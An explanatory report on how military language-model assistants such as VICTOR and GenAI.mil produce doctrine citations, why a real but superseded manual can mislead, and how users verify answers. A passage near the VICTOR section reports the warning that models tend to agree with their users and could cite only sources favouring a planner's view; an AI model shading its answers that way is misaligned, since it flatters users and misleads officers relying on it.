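# Doctrine citations and source links as credibility signals in military language-model tools

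## How a military assistant produces a citation, and what the citation can show

Military language-model assistants are chat programs that answer staff questions in ordinary prose. A user might ask how to lay out an order or what an earlier unit learned in similar terrain. Some assistants, including the US Army's VICTOR, attach citations to their answers. A citation is a marker in an answer that names a source for a claim, and a source link is a citation the user can open. The source may be a field manual, a lessons-learned report, a web page or an intelligence report.

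Citations let a reader check an answer. They can also make the answer look better supported before the reader has opened the sources, so an officer may trust it more than the cited material justifies. A citation's value depends partly on how the software produced it, which the finished answer rarely shows.

### From a shelf of manuals to an answer

A language model on its own writes from patterns learned in training, without consulting a manual, so it can produce a convincing paragraph number for a paragraph that doesn't exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a document collection and a language model then writes an answer from the passages found. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) note in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that RAG tends to reduce inaccurate answers and gives users sources to follow.

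Products follow roughly the same steps to produce a citation. For example, a brigade staff officer might receive an order 24 hours before an operation and ask the assistant how much of that time the headquarters should keep for its own planning.

1. Long before the question arrives, the system cuts each manual into passages, often of a few hundred words, and files each one with a label giving the publication, the edition and the page or paragraph. A cut can fall between a rule and its exception.
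2. A small model converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system converts the officer's question in the same way and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p, which is q·p / (|q||p|) and approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction. Many systems run a keyword search alongside, because it is better at catching exact strings such as "FM 5-0".
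4. The system pastes the best few matches into the model's input, numbers them, and adds the question with an instruction to answer from those passages. Supplying a model with text to answer from goes by the name of grounding.
5. The model writes the answer. The passages influence it, but so does everything the model absorbed in training, so grounding does not guarantee that the answer follows the text.
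6. The software turns each marker into a readable reference, using the label from step 1, and often into a link.

Step 3 doesn't check whether a manual is still in force. Two editions of the same paragraph will have nearly the same vector, and the older one may well rank first unless the system is set to filter by date, which only works if the dates were entered correctly at step 1.

Much also depends on who adds documents to the collection. Tradewind AI, a Pentagon site for AI tools, describes the Army prototype CamoGPT as "an experiment only". CamoGPT offers RAG over documents that users upload themselves, and lets them share sets of files with colleagues. It could therefore answer one officer's question from an old copy of a manual that another officer uploaded.

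### When the marker goes on

A tool can attach citations in two main ways, and a user can seldom tell from the screen which one it used. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares them. In generation-time citation, the model writes the text and the markers together in a single pass. This is quick, but *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) points out that approaches that merely ask for markers in the prompt depend on how precisely the model follows the requested format. In post-hoc citation, the model drafts the answer, and a separate pass then adds or checks the sources.

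That second pass is usually another search. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes a workflow in which the system searches with the question and the finished answer, attaches the documents it finds, and may then edit statements that the documents don't support. *C$^2$-Cite* describes other methods that trace an answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, which requires more computation.

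When a tool searches for evidence is separate from when it adds the citation marker. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that, among published methods that draw on outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before the model writes and 18% look for it afterwards. In most of the rest, the evidence comes with the task, as when a user asks for a summary of a document. These figures describe published research, and the mix among products in use could be quite different.

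Saxena and colleagues compared both kinds of citation on four datasets, mostly using one small open model of 8 billion parameters. Two annotators from a university library judged 100 outputs for each pairing of method and dataset. On average, they found every claim properly backed in 78% of the post-hoc outputs and 69% of the generation-time ones. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims for verification, generation-time citation scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but supplied only 27% of the citations it should have, against 74% for post-hoc citation. Saxena and colleagues recommend the post-hoc approach for most high-stakes work. I would not apply these percentages to a current military assistant, since the model was small and none of the datasets consists of military doctrine.

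That recommendation has a drawback, though. On FEVER, the post-hoc systems received a finished statement and then searched for a source, so the source may support the statement but cannot have influenced it. Ding and colleagues used the same approach in their experiment, running a web search on ChatGPT's answer and displaying the top results as its citations. A user who assumes the answer came from a source cited this way is mistaken, even when the source is a good one.

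### Why a manual reference carries weight

Doctrine is a military's officially approved principles and procedures, published in manuals that it periodically replaces. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) divides Army doctrine into three kinds of publication. Army doctrine publications (ADPs) contain the fundamental principles, field manuals (FMs) describe how the Army carries out operations under them, and Army techniques publications (ATPs) give methods for particular tasks. If two conflict, an ADP takes precedence over an FM, and an FM over an ATP.

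The number after the letters indicates the subject. In *Army Intelligence and Security Doctrine*, a public list that the Federation of American Scientists maintains, the 2-0 manuals cover intelligence, 3-0 operations and 7-0 training. The same number can stay in use through many editions. By the U.S. Army's count, its main operations manual went through 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, or about one every five years. A change in doctrine can take up to five years to reach the whole force, so at any time some officers will have learned a version that is no longer valid. A superseded manual is a genuine manual that is no longer in force because a later edition has replaced it.

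Staff officers have good reasons to defer to a manual reference. The Army teaches doctrine as its common professional language, and a commander can issue a short order because subordinates already know what its terms require. Citing a manual in a planning meeting therefore appeals to something everyone present has accepted. The primer also acknowledges that nobody can be an expert in all of doctrine, and says officers should know which publications to consult for an unfamiliar kind of operation. An assistant would be most useful in those operations, but I suspect its user would also be least likely to notice a wrong reference there.

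According to the same primer, doctrine "is authoritative but requires judgment in application" and is not a catalogue of answers to specific problems. Some of it is prescriptive, such as the nine-line medical evacuation request, which soldiers must complete the same way every time. Most of it is descriptive, which means that leaders should adjust it to circumstances, but the citation marker looks the same for both kinds.

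### Five questions to put to a citation

A link to a real manual proves less than it seems to, because a citation can pass or fail on five separate points and may pass several while failing the one that matters.

| Question | How to settle it | What a failure amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open it, or find it in an official catalogue | An invalid citation: broken, invented or leading to the wrong place |
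| Is it in force? | Compare the edition with the Army's current list | A superseded source |
| Is it on the subject? | Read the passage and what surrounds it | Usually an irrelevant citation: a real source that neither supports nor contradicts the claim |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Read the passage by itself and see whether it shows the claim to be true or officially prescribed | An unsupported claim |
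| Did it shape the answer? | Examine the system, since the page cannot show it | A lack of faithfulness: the source was an attachment |

Armies divide planning time by a rule of thumb called the one-third/two-thirds rule. As the consultant Hajek describes it in *1/3 – 2/3 Planning Rule*, leaders take a third of the time until the deadline to make their plan and leave the rest to their subordinates. Suppose the assistant answers that the brigade with 24 hours should keep 8 and leave 16 to its battalions, and cites FM 5-0.

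FM 5-0 exists, so the citation meets the minimum standard of pointing to a real source, provided that the paragraph it names exists too. A RAG system can avoid invented paragraph numbers when the software builds the reference from a stored label. If the model generates the number itself, it can still invent one.

Checking whether the source is in force takes more work, because the Army has used the number FM 5-0 for different manuals. The 2010 edition was titled *The Operations Process*, and the U.S. Army presented it as "moving beyond planning and orders production". In 2022 the Army revived the number for a manual titled *Planning and Orders Production*, which the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced as "the return of an FM 5-0". According to the catalogue record of the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), the new manual replaced six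 chapters and four appendices of FM 6-0, the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), a copy of which is on an official Army website. Study-aid websites describe another FM 5-0 dated November 2024, so even the 2022 edition needs checking against the Army's publishing site before it is treated as current.

An assistant could easily cite an outdated manual. In July 2024 the FAS list still gave the March 2010 edition of FM 5-0, without the "superseded by" note it attaches to many other manuals, though the page warns that its copies may be out of date. A collection built from that list would contain a real Army manual with the right number on the cover, but it would be twelve years older than the manual that later took over the number.

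A citation can point to an official source that covers the wrong subject. The U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* on annual training guidance uses "One-third/two-thirds rule" as a heading, so a search for the phrase would probably rank it highly. But the fact sheet is about planning time in the months before a training year, with a division publishing its guidance 12 months ahead and a company four months ahead. It is a weak source at best for how a brigade should divide the 24 hours before an operation.

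Whether a citation supports the assistant's answer depends on the exact wording of the cited paragraph, so it has to be checked against the edition in force rather than a summary. Hajek describes leaders taking a third of the time, while an article on Soldier Systems, a trade site, treats the third as a ceiling that protects the time subordinates need to prepare. If the paragraph in the current FM 5-0 sets a ceiling, it supports "use at most 8 hours" but does not quite support "keep 8 hours", and a staff that could finish in five hours would be wrong to use the other three. No edition can confirm the 24-hour figure, which came from the officer. If three hours have already passed since the order arrived, the remaining time should be split into 7 and 14 hours.

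The last question, whether the cited passage produced the answer, is the hardest to answer from the outside. The rule appears all over the internet, so it was very likely in the model's training data, and the model could produce 8 and 16 without any manual. One test is to run the question again with the passage removed, or with "one third" changed to "one quarter". If the answer is still 8 and 16, the passage did not produce it. This may not matter while the answer is right, but it would matter if the Army changed the rule, because a model relying on its training could keep giving the old division while citing the new manual.

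### A perfect citation and an open question

Suppose the citation passes every check: the manual is current, the paragraph is about operations, its wording matches the answer, and the answer came from it. The officer then knows how doctrine divides the time, but not whether 8 hours is enough for this brigade to plan this operation. That depends on how complicated the mission is, how much the staff already knows about the ground and the enemy, and whether its communications work. A road move might need two hours of planning, while a river crossing against resistance might need more than the whole 24.

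If every headquarters follows the rule, the battalions keep a third of their 16 hours and pass on about 10 hours 40 minutes, and the companies keep a third of that and leave their platoons roughly 7 hours. Perez (2025) observes in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, an Army lessons-learned paper, that courses for junior leaders typically allow four to eight hours for a short planning exercise, while units in the field may have to plan in one to two. Because the rule sets only a proportion, a unit can follow it however little time it has, so a company with three hours can take its one hour and still produce a bad plan.

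The officer may become more confident that the timeline will work after seeing "FM 5-0" beside the answer. Some of that confidence is justified, since the source does support the division of time. The rest is unwarranted trust, which is trust in an answer that the cited material does not justify. It is hard to measure directly because nobody can quantify how much trust a given paragraph deserves, so researchers keep the answer the same and change only the citation. If people rate the answer higher when it cites a worthless source, the source cannot have justified the difference.

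Such ratings capture stated trust, which is what people report when asked. Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it, as when the officer types 8 and 16 into the timeline and the order goes out. Ding and colleagues draw on earlier studies to warn that a rise in trust does not necessarily lead to more reliance. An officer might rate the assistant highly and still ask the operations officer, or rate it poorly on a questionnaire and still paste in its timeline because the briefing starts in twenty minutes. Checking, meaning any inspection of a citation, is a separate behavior, and studies have counted anything from hovering over a marker to opening the source and reading it.

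For a military staff, reliance is the more important of the two, because the plan is what reaches the troops. Staff work also passes between people, so a reference that one officer copies onto a slide may persuade a commander who never saw the assistant's answer and has no link to open. A questionnaire given to a single user would miss this effect. The effect is an inference from how staffs work, and no experiment described here has measured it.

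## Two US military tools that cite sources: VICTOR and GenAI.mil

Officials have presented sources as a safeguard against error in two US military tools. VICTOR, which the Army is still testing, is an assistant that answers from the Army's own records. GenAI.mil is a chat platform for the whole Pentagon, and well over a million people have signed up for it. Its answers can draw on the web and on files that users upload.

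### What VICTOR is, and whether it has launched

VICTOR, run by the Army's Combined Arms Command at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, combines a discussion forum with a chatbot called VictorBot. WIRED described a prototype in April 2026. According to NDTV's summary of that report, soldiers can ask about mission planning or setting up equipment, and the chatbot answers with links to what other service members have written. The News International's *AI on the battlefield*, which also draws on WIRED, describes answers that cite particular posts and discussions. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Nielsen, who leads the project, wants it to keep soldiers from repeating the same mistakes from one mission to the next.

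The reported size of VICTOR's collection has grown, though the counts may not all measure the same thing. In April Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, spoke of more than 500 data repositories. In August Paul Reese, a director at the Army's Combined Arms Center, told a conference that the Army had identified some 1,600 databases and was beginning to load them that week, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). By 10 September the system had access to more than 1,500, according to MeriTalk's *Army Eyes Pre-Christmas Launch for ‘Victor’ AI Tool* (2026). The databases hold doctrine, after-action reviews (a unit's own account of how an exercise or operation went), professional papers, course material, unit histories and staff data. VICTOR is supposed to rely on these rather than on the open internet.

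Nobody has publicly explained how VICTOR produces its citations. NDTV writes that the Army trained the model on the repositories, while The News International writes that the Army fed them into the system. The difference matters because only a search step can reliably supply a link to a real post. Miller's description of a chatbot that cites lessons from different units fits retrieval-augmented generation better, but it does not show whether VICTOR adds citations while writing an answer or afterwards.

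VICTOR's Army-wide launch has slipped. In August 2026 the Army released the tool to a first group of soldiers and civilian staff and planned to give it to the whole force "this fall", according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026). Reese spoke of starting in October. On 10 September Lieutenant General James Isenhower, who commands the Combined Arms Center, told reporters he would like to launch before Christmas but was in no hurry. No news report of a launch had appeared by early November.

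MeriTalk reports that Isenhower has set two conditions for VICTOR. The system must reach enough databases, with data standardized well enough, to return quick and authoritative answers, and soldiers must be able to access it easily from their own phones. Neither condition, as reported, requires a minimum rate of correct answers or correct citations. Isenhower also said he wanted the system "to land with authority", so it matters whether its answers are reliable enough to justify that authority.

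### The developers' case for citations

Miller told WIRED that citing factual sources would help to reduce errors. This makes sense because an assistant that has to answer from retrieved passages is less likely to make things up. Excluding the open internet removes another source of error. When a mistake does get through, a citation gives the reader a place to start checking.

Miller's example is electromagnetic warfare, the contest over radio, radar and other signals. He called it "such a hard topic" and said the chatbot could bring together lessons from different units. Those lessons are often in databases that soldiers elsewhere have never heard of. The fair comparison for VICTOR is therefore often an officer who asks whoever is nearby or never finds the material at all, rather than one who patiently reads the right manual. An imperfect answer with a link to another unit's experience could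 easily serve that officer better.

It is also useful to include soldiers' posts alongside doctrine, because doctrine changes slowly and a post can describe what happened last week. Reese expects VICTOR to compare the two and identify where a significant share of the force is not following doctrine, which might lead the Army to change the doctrine.

Citations seem most useful when a single approved source answers the question. In one of MeriTalk's examples, a soldier in a motor pool asks how to carry out preventive maintenance on a vehicle, and VICTOR provides the technical manual and guides the soldier through the steps. The soldier can then check each instruction against the manual while at the vehicle.

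Miller's claim, though, is about mistakes in the answers. The number of mistakes that people act on matters more to a unit, and it also depends on how many they catch. If a fraction e of answers is wrong and users catch a fraction c of those, then e × (1 − c) of all answers are wrong and get used anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 answers in 100 are wrong without citations and wary users catch half, so 10 wrong answers get used. Citations cut the errors to 12, but users who see manual numbers relax and catch only one in ten. About 11 wrong answers then get used, so the unit is slightly worse off with a more accurate tool. But if links make checking so easy that users catch three quarters of the 12, only 3 get used. To support their case, the developers therefore need evidence about what users do as well as what the model writes.

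### A soldier's post behind the same marker as a manual

MeriTalk also gives the example of a company planner who asks how to include the electromagnetic spectrum in a training exercise. Suppose VICTOR advises moving the antennas well away from the command post so that an enemy who locates the signal does not locate the commander. Suppose it also puts one citation after that advice. The citation could lead to several kinds of document.

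| Source behind the marker | What the passage can show, read by itself |
|---|---|
| A soldier's post | One person reports that a unit did this, and perhaps how it went |
| An after-action review | A unit recorded it after one exercise or operation |
| A journal article | An author argues for it |
| Course material | An Army course teaches it |
| A manual in force | The Army prescribes or recommends it |

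All of these sources can be genuine and relevant, but only the manual shows that the advice is official. A post can fully support the statement "one unit moved its antennas and was not found", but one success is not enough evidence for the assistant to advise "move the antennas". The unit may have been lucky, or the opposing force may not have been looking.

The public descriptions of VICTOR share the word "authoritative" but do not explain whether its markers distinguish a post from a manual. Nielsen told WIRED that VICTOR would be one of the only sources with access to "authoritative Army information", and MeriTalk uses the same adjective for the answers. The word suits a field manual, but a soldier's post is not authoritative just because it is in an Army-owned database.

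The Army already separates raw reports from finished lessons in another system. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024) describes Quick-Fire, which tracks observations from first receipt to the delivery of finalized lessons. Its dashboard draws on observations, doctrine and Center for Army Lessons Learned publications, much the same materials that VICTOR combines. If the databases record whether an item is a raw report or a finished lesson, VICTOR could show a word such as "post", "lesson" or "manual" beside each link. The label would take up only a few characters, and a user in a hurry could use it to decide whether a source link is worth opening before the order goes out.

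A narrower collection avoids much of the problem. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers questions about topics like waivers from a curated set of approved processes and guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Recruiters don't have to wonder whether a source it cites is somebody's opinion, as long as the curators keep the set current. But Staff Sgt. Star could not answer questions about what a unit learned about jamming last month. VICTOR was built to cover a broader range of material, so its users have more to check.

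Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in the WIRED report that language models' habit of agreeing with their users could do serious harm in intelligence analysis. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) mentions the same worry about high-stakes combat. Neither account ties the warning to citations, but the same habit could affect which sources an assistant cites. With 1,500 databases to search, an assistant that leans towards its user's view will nearly always find some unit that once did what the user has in mind. An officer would then see a real source that appears to support the plan, but not, say, four other posts from units for which it failed.

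A synthesized answer can also contain a conclusion that none of its sources contains. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical case that Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave at a conference in November. An organization gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply information, equipment readiness data and deployment plans, then asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The system can produce an assessment that appears in no single document. Lee was concerned about secrecy, since the assessment may be more sensitive than the data behind it. The case also shows a problem with citations, because links to all four sources could be accurate without any of them supporting the conclusion. A reader who opened every link would still have to redo the reasoning that connects the sources.

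### Sparing soldiers the links

In the Army's August statement, Nielsen says the project is moving soldiers away from combing through "a haystack of links" to websites and documents that may not contain the answer. He wants them to get instant answers with only the most relevant resources.

Soldiers need some of the source links to check an answer. A soldier who searches by hand sees each document's title, date and usually its type before using it, and may notice that two documents disagree. VICTOR would process the documents and give the soldier an answer. This could make checking easier, because opening two well-chosen sources takes far less time than searching dozens of portals, but it could also make checking seem unnecessary, because the soldier already has an answer and has stopped looking. Experiments on whether people open cited sources give some idea of which effect is more likely,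 but no published study has examined how soldiers use VICTOR.

Phone access may also affect how useful the citations are. Isenhower wants access to be as simple as consumer banking, with facial recognition and two-step identification. A short answer is much easier to read on a phone than a field manual of hundreds of pages, and the sentence that limits a rule may be on the page after it. A link that opens the cited paragraph with the surrounding text would therefore help much more than one that opens the cover of a long PDF. The Army has not said which kind of link VICTOR uses.

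Personal profiles would make it harder to check an answer by asking VICTOR again. Reese described soldiers entering details about themselves so that the system could suggest techniques suited to their theater and terrain, with the profile updating when they transfer. A soldier in Alaska and one in a jungle should get different advice, but a supervisor who repeats a subordinate's question might get a different answer with different sources and not know whether the cause was an error or a different profile. Opening the source cited in the subordinate's original answer would be a safer check.

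### GenAI.mil and its claim about grounding

GenAI.mil is much larger and less specialized than VICTOR. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The Pentagon added Grok for Government at about the same time. By then, over 1.7 million of more than 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to a Pentagon release quoted in The Western Journal's *ChatGPT, Grok Officially Join Pentagon as Weapons of War* (2026). That figure counts everyone who has joined, including anyone who tried the site once and left.

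The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, makes a stronger claim than Miller's in its launch statement. It says that Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation and grounds its answers in Google Search "to ensure outputs are reliable", and that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (statements the model has made up). Grounding plausibly does reduce hallucinations, though the department gives no figure to support "dramatically". But it can't ensure reliability, because the model can still misrepresent a source and the source itself can be wrong.

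GenAI.mil can base its answers on files that users upload or on material from the web. According to ExecutiveGov, the Marine Corps lists document upload, retrieval from files that users provide, secure web grounding and "deep research" functions among the platform's features. A user who uploads a file has chosen the source and probably knows what it is. If the user asks for a summary of a 60-page order, a citation to the file can show that the summary matches the order, but not that the file is the latest version. For that, the user has to rely on what they know about the file, and a colleague who receives the summary without the file lacks that knowledge.

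With web grounding, a search engine chooses the source. For a military question, that may be an official site, but it may also be a trade blog, a study aid or an old copy of a manual on a public archive. VICTOR's designers exclude the open internet to keep its sources authoritative, while the GenAI.mil statement presents internet access as a reason the tool is reliable. Both approaches can make sense, since the web is better for looking up a commercial part or yesterday's news but is a poor place to check which paragraph of a manual is in force.

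The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that, with more models available, users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing the three answers may well reveal mistakes in reading or arithmetic. But if a user gives all three models the same outdated file, they will probably all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement is no evidence that the file is correct.

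GenAI.mil can cite only the kinds of data it is allowed to handle. These include controlled unclassified information but not classified material, personal data or health records, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide for Marines. Many plans have a classified part. An assistant that works only from the unclassified part can cite it accurately and still miss a decisive fact, and the citation would not reveal the gap.

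### The Marine Corps rule: verify before use

The Marine Corps opened GenAI.mil to Marines in a message of 21 January 2026, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, which also put one deputy commandant in charge of generative AI across the service. According to ExecutiveGov's report on the message, the Marine Corps warns that outputs may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and requires users to verify results independently before using them in official products. Users remain accountable for whatever they produce from the platform's answers.

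The rule continues the approach of the U.S. Marine Corps' first guidance on generative AI, issued in December 2024, which told users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". The Corps made users responsible for any output they accepted and for any product or decision that came of it. Its accompanying announcement, *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warned that these systems can produce "ungrounded information". The guidance did not ban the technology and, as Breaking Defense (2025) observed, urged leaders to let their Marines try it. Marine Corps University, which educates the service's officers, applies a similar standard to coursework. Students must judge outputs for accuracy, quality and relevance, and are responsible for the work they hand in.

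The Pentagon's launch statement says that grounding ensures reliable outputs, while the January message tells users of the same platform to assume that an output may be wrong. The two can be reconciled, since a tool can be much improved and still need checking. But a user rushing to finish a report may remember only the message that suits the deadline.

The word "independently" in the rule is hard to interpret, and ExecutiveGov's summary gives no procedure for it. On a lenient reading, a Marine verifies a claim by opening the cited source and finding the claim there. On a stricter reading, this only confirms that the assistant copied correctly, and the Marine must still check elsewhere whether the source is right and in force. The lenient check would catch an invented article but miss an outdated manual, because the manual does contain the claim. Army doctrine writers have encountered both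 kinds of error in their own work. For a claim about doctrine, the stricter check need not be onerous, since the service's official catalogue shows which edition to read.

Verification takes time, and saving time is the main attraction of these tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that one tool his team built had cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. His team works with several platforms, including GenAI.mil. MeriTalk did not report whether the 90 seconds include a human check. If they don't, a user could spend ten minutes checking and still finish eight and a half minutes sooner than before, so users have time to follow the rule, at least for a short report. But they will feel pressure not to follow it once a headquarters gets used to a report in 90 seconds, because an officer who takes eleven and a half minutes will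 look slow.

### What neither tool has shown

The official claims would be easier to judge with two figures for each tool. Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that the cited passage supports. The checking rate is the share of answers for which a user opened at least one source. Neither figure appears in the Army's August statement on VICTOR or in what AFCEA and MeriTalk report from Reese and Isenhower. The Pentagon gives no measurement with its claim about hallucinations on GenAI.mil. The Army and the Pentagon may have such figures internally.

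VICTOR's first group of users could supply both before the wider launch. The Army would need to sample answers, have people who know the doctrine read each cited passage, and record separately whether the source was in force and whether it supported the claim. It should report results for posts and manuals separately, since a good average could hide poor results for one of them. Counting opened links is easier because software can log them, but a log doesn't show whether the soldier read the page. The testers are also described as innovators, so they may well be more curious about a new tool and more patient with its sources than a tired staff officer.

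## Army doctrine writers: an invented article and an outdated manual

Writers at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, which produces many of the Army's manuals, started with the AI tool CamoGPT and now also use the commercial models on GenAI.mil, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. They ask the tools to simplify a draft, look for patterns across 20 or 30 documents, or find a historical example. The directorate's staff have described catching articles that the tools invented and a test question that a tool based on a manual the Army had replaced.

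### An article that nobody wrote

Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, told Task & Purpose that the hallucination he and his colleagues see most often is an invented source. He gave the example of a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones in *Military Review*, an Army professional journal, though he seems to have meant it as a typical case rather than a particular incident. The writers catch such a source when they look for it and find that it doesn't exist.

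The reference is convincing because every part is plausible. The journal is real, and a colonel named Jones could easily have written for it in 1994. Checking the reference takes some effort, since a failed search may only mean that the year or title is slightly wrong. But anyone who can search the journal's back issues can do it, even without knowing the subject.

Building references from stored labels prevents many of these errors, and a source link lets the reader quickly check for an invented article, since there is nothing to open. Neither measure helps with an outdated manual, which has a proper label and opens normally.

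### A test question from an old manual

An AI tool based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual, according to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), an article from the Army's public affairs staff. The error was noticed only because the person creating the test was an expert on the topic.

Stenson does not name the manual or the tool, and DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* found it unclear which data the tools were using. The tool may have retrieved an old copy from a collection, a user may have uploaded one, or the model may have written the question from its training data. The training data probably contains more about a manual that has been online for years than about its replacement, and in that case deleting the old file would not help.

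Stenson also doesn't mention whether the tool displayed a citation. If it did, and the citation was accurate, it led to a genuine Army manual containing the material in the question. An outdated manual is harder to notice than an invented article because it is a real, official source on the right subject, and the passage supports the claim when read by itself. The only problem is that the manual is no longer in force, which a reader can't tell from the passage.

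A reader also can't tell from a manual's cover whether it has been replaced. The cover of the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) identifies the edition it replaced, dated 6 October 2017, but could not name its own successor, which the Army had yet to write. The notice that a manual is obsolete appears in the next edition, and a reader who has just found a suitable passage in the old one has little reason to look for it.

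An outdated test question can penalize people who know the current doctrine and reward those who studied the old one. Stenson reports that people at the directorate are also making self-study tools to prepare for internal certification. Learners are much less likely than experts to notice that a practice question is out of date.

### What the directorate requires of its writers

The directorate's head, Richard Creed, told Stenson that humans will check every line a language model produces for accuracy, and that the tools must not become "a crutch". All staff receive basic training in AI, and each doctrine division is to have one highly trained specialist, whom the directorate calls a master gunner. Creed compared this to teaching every soldier basic lifesaving while assigning a medic to each platoon. The directorate is also adding AI practices to its course for new doctrine writers and working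 with industry on a tool built for them. McMahan holds that somebody has to validate the output, and told Task & Purpose that he is "paid to check it".

Reviewing every line should catch an invented article if the reviewer tries to find each source. Like the lenient reading of the Marine Corps rule, it may miss an outdated manual unless the reviewer looks up the current edition or already knows the subject. Task & Purpose notes that doctrine writers are not necessarily experts in everything they write about, and McMahan describes taking AI-assisted language to experts for a second check. A brigade staff preparing an order overnight may not have an expert to ask.

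### What changed between editions of FM 3-0

FM 3-0 is the Army's main operations manual, and the Army issued new editions in October 2017, October 2022 and March 2025. An outdated citation does more harm if the Army has since changed the cited passage.

The Army replaced its operational concept, its overall idea of how it fights, in 2022. The U.S. Army (2017) presented the 2017 edition as a description of unified land operations, which emphasized coordinating the Army's actions with those of its partners. The 2022 edition established multidomain operations, which combine capabilities from land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* (Jones, 2025) also describes this change. If an AI tool used the 2017 edition to grade a test question about the Army's operational concept, it would mark "unified land operations" as correct and "multidomain operations"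 as wrong. Many officers would notice the error because the concept's name changed.

A change to one of the manual's imperatives would be easier to miss. The 2022 edition introduced nine imperatives, which are actions that Army forces must take to defeat an enemy with acceptable losses, including "Make initial contact with the smallest element possible." If a unit meets the enemy with only a few soldiers, most of it stays out of the fight while the commander decides what to do. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) gives the March 2025 wording as "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible". An officer who had only the older wording might send a few scouts ahead on foot, while the newer wording would prompt the officer to consider a drone.

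However, the U.S. Army had already told units in the 2022 edition, six pages after the list, to try to use sensors and unmanned systems to make first contact. An assistant that retrieved that paragraph would give nearly the same advice as the current manual, but one that retrieved only the list would leave out the advice about drones. An outdated manual can still contain correct advice, and how misleading it is may depend on where the software split the text.

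The definition of multidomain operations hardly changed between the 2022 and 2025 editions of FM 3-0. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, quotes the newer version, in which forces exploit advantages "to achieve objectives". In the 2022 version, they exploited advantages "that achieve objectives". The 2022 edition presented the definition as its own new term, while the 2025 edition credits ADP 3-0, the higher-ranking publication on operations. An answer that quoted the 2022 definition would be correct for practical purposes, but it would cite an old edition of a manual that is no longer the authority for the term.

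Small differences like this could also discourage checking. An officer who looks up three outdated citations and finds the current text practically the same may well skip the fourth. Wording is also an unreliable clue to a passage's age. Breaking Defense described the 2022 edition as a complete rewrite, but most of the 2017 text had come from earlier editions.

### How a search can return the old edition

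If a collection holds both the 2022 and the 2025 editions and an officer asks about making contact with the enemy, a simplified keyword search can rank the old imperative first. The search ignores small words such as "with" and "the", which leaves six words in the 2022 imperative and eight in the 2025 version. With one vector entry per word, the cosine score is the number of shared words divided by √(words in the question × words in the imperative).

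The question "initial contact with the smallest element" has four words left after removing "with" and "the". The 2022 imperative contains all four and scores 4/√(4 × 6), or 0.82. The 2025 version lacks "initial" and scores 3/√(4 × 8), or 0.53.

| Officer's question | Score of 2022 imperative | Score of 2025 imperative |
|---|---|---|
| "Initial contact with the smallest element" | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| "How should a unit make contact with the enemy?" | 0.41 | 0.35 |
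| "Make contact with unmanned systems" | 0.41 | 0.71 |

An officer who learned the 2022 edition will probably use its vocabulary, as in the first row, and so get the old text back. The neutral question also favors the old imperative, only because the old one is shorter. The new version comes first only for an officer who already mentions unmanned systems and so needs it least.

Real systems compare longer passages and usually match meanings as well as words, so their scores and perhaps their rankings would differ.

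Many systems give the model several passages, so it may receive both versions. This helps if each passage is labeled with its edition and the system instructs the model to prefer the one in force. Otherwise, the model could use the old version, or combine the two in one sentence with a single citation.

Filtering documents by age wouldn't solve the problem. Small Wars Journal's *New FM 3-05 Delivers on the Promise to Streamline & Integrate* (2025) reports that on 26 June 2025 the Army replaced the January 2014 edition of FM 3-05, its special operations manual. In May 2025, therefore, the eleven-year-old FM 3-05 was still in force, while an edition of FM 3-0 less than three years old was not. A five-year age limit would have excluded the valid manual and kept the obsolete one.

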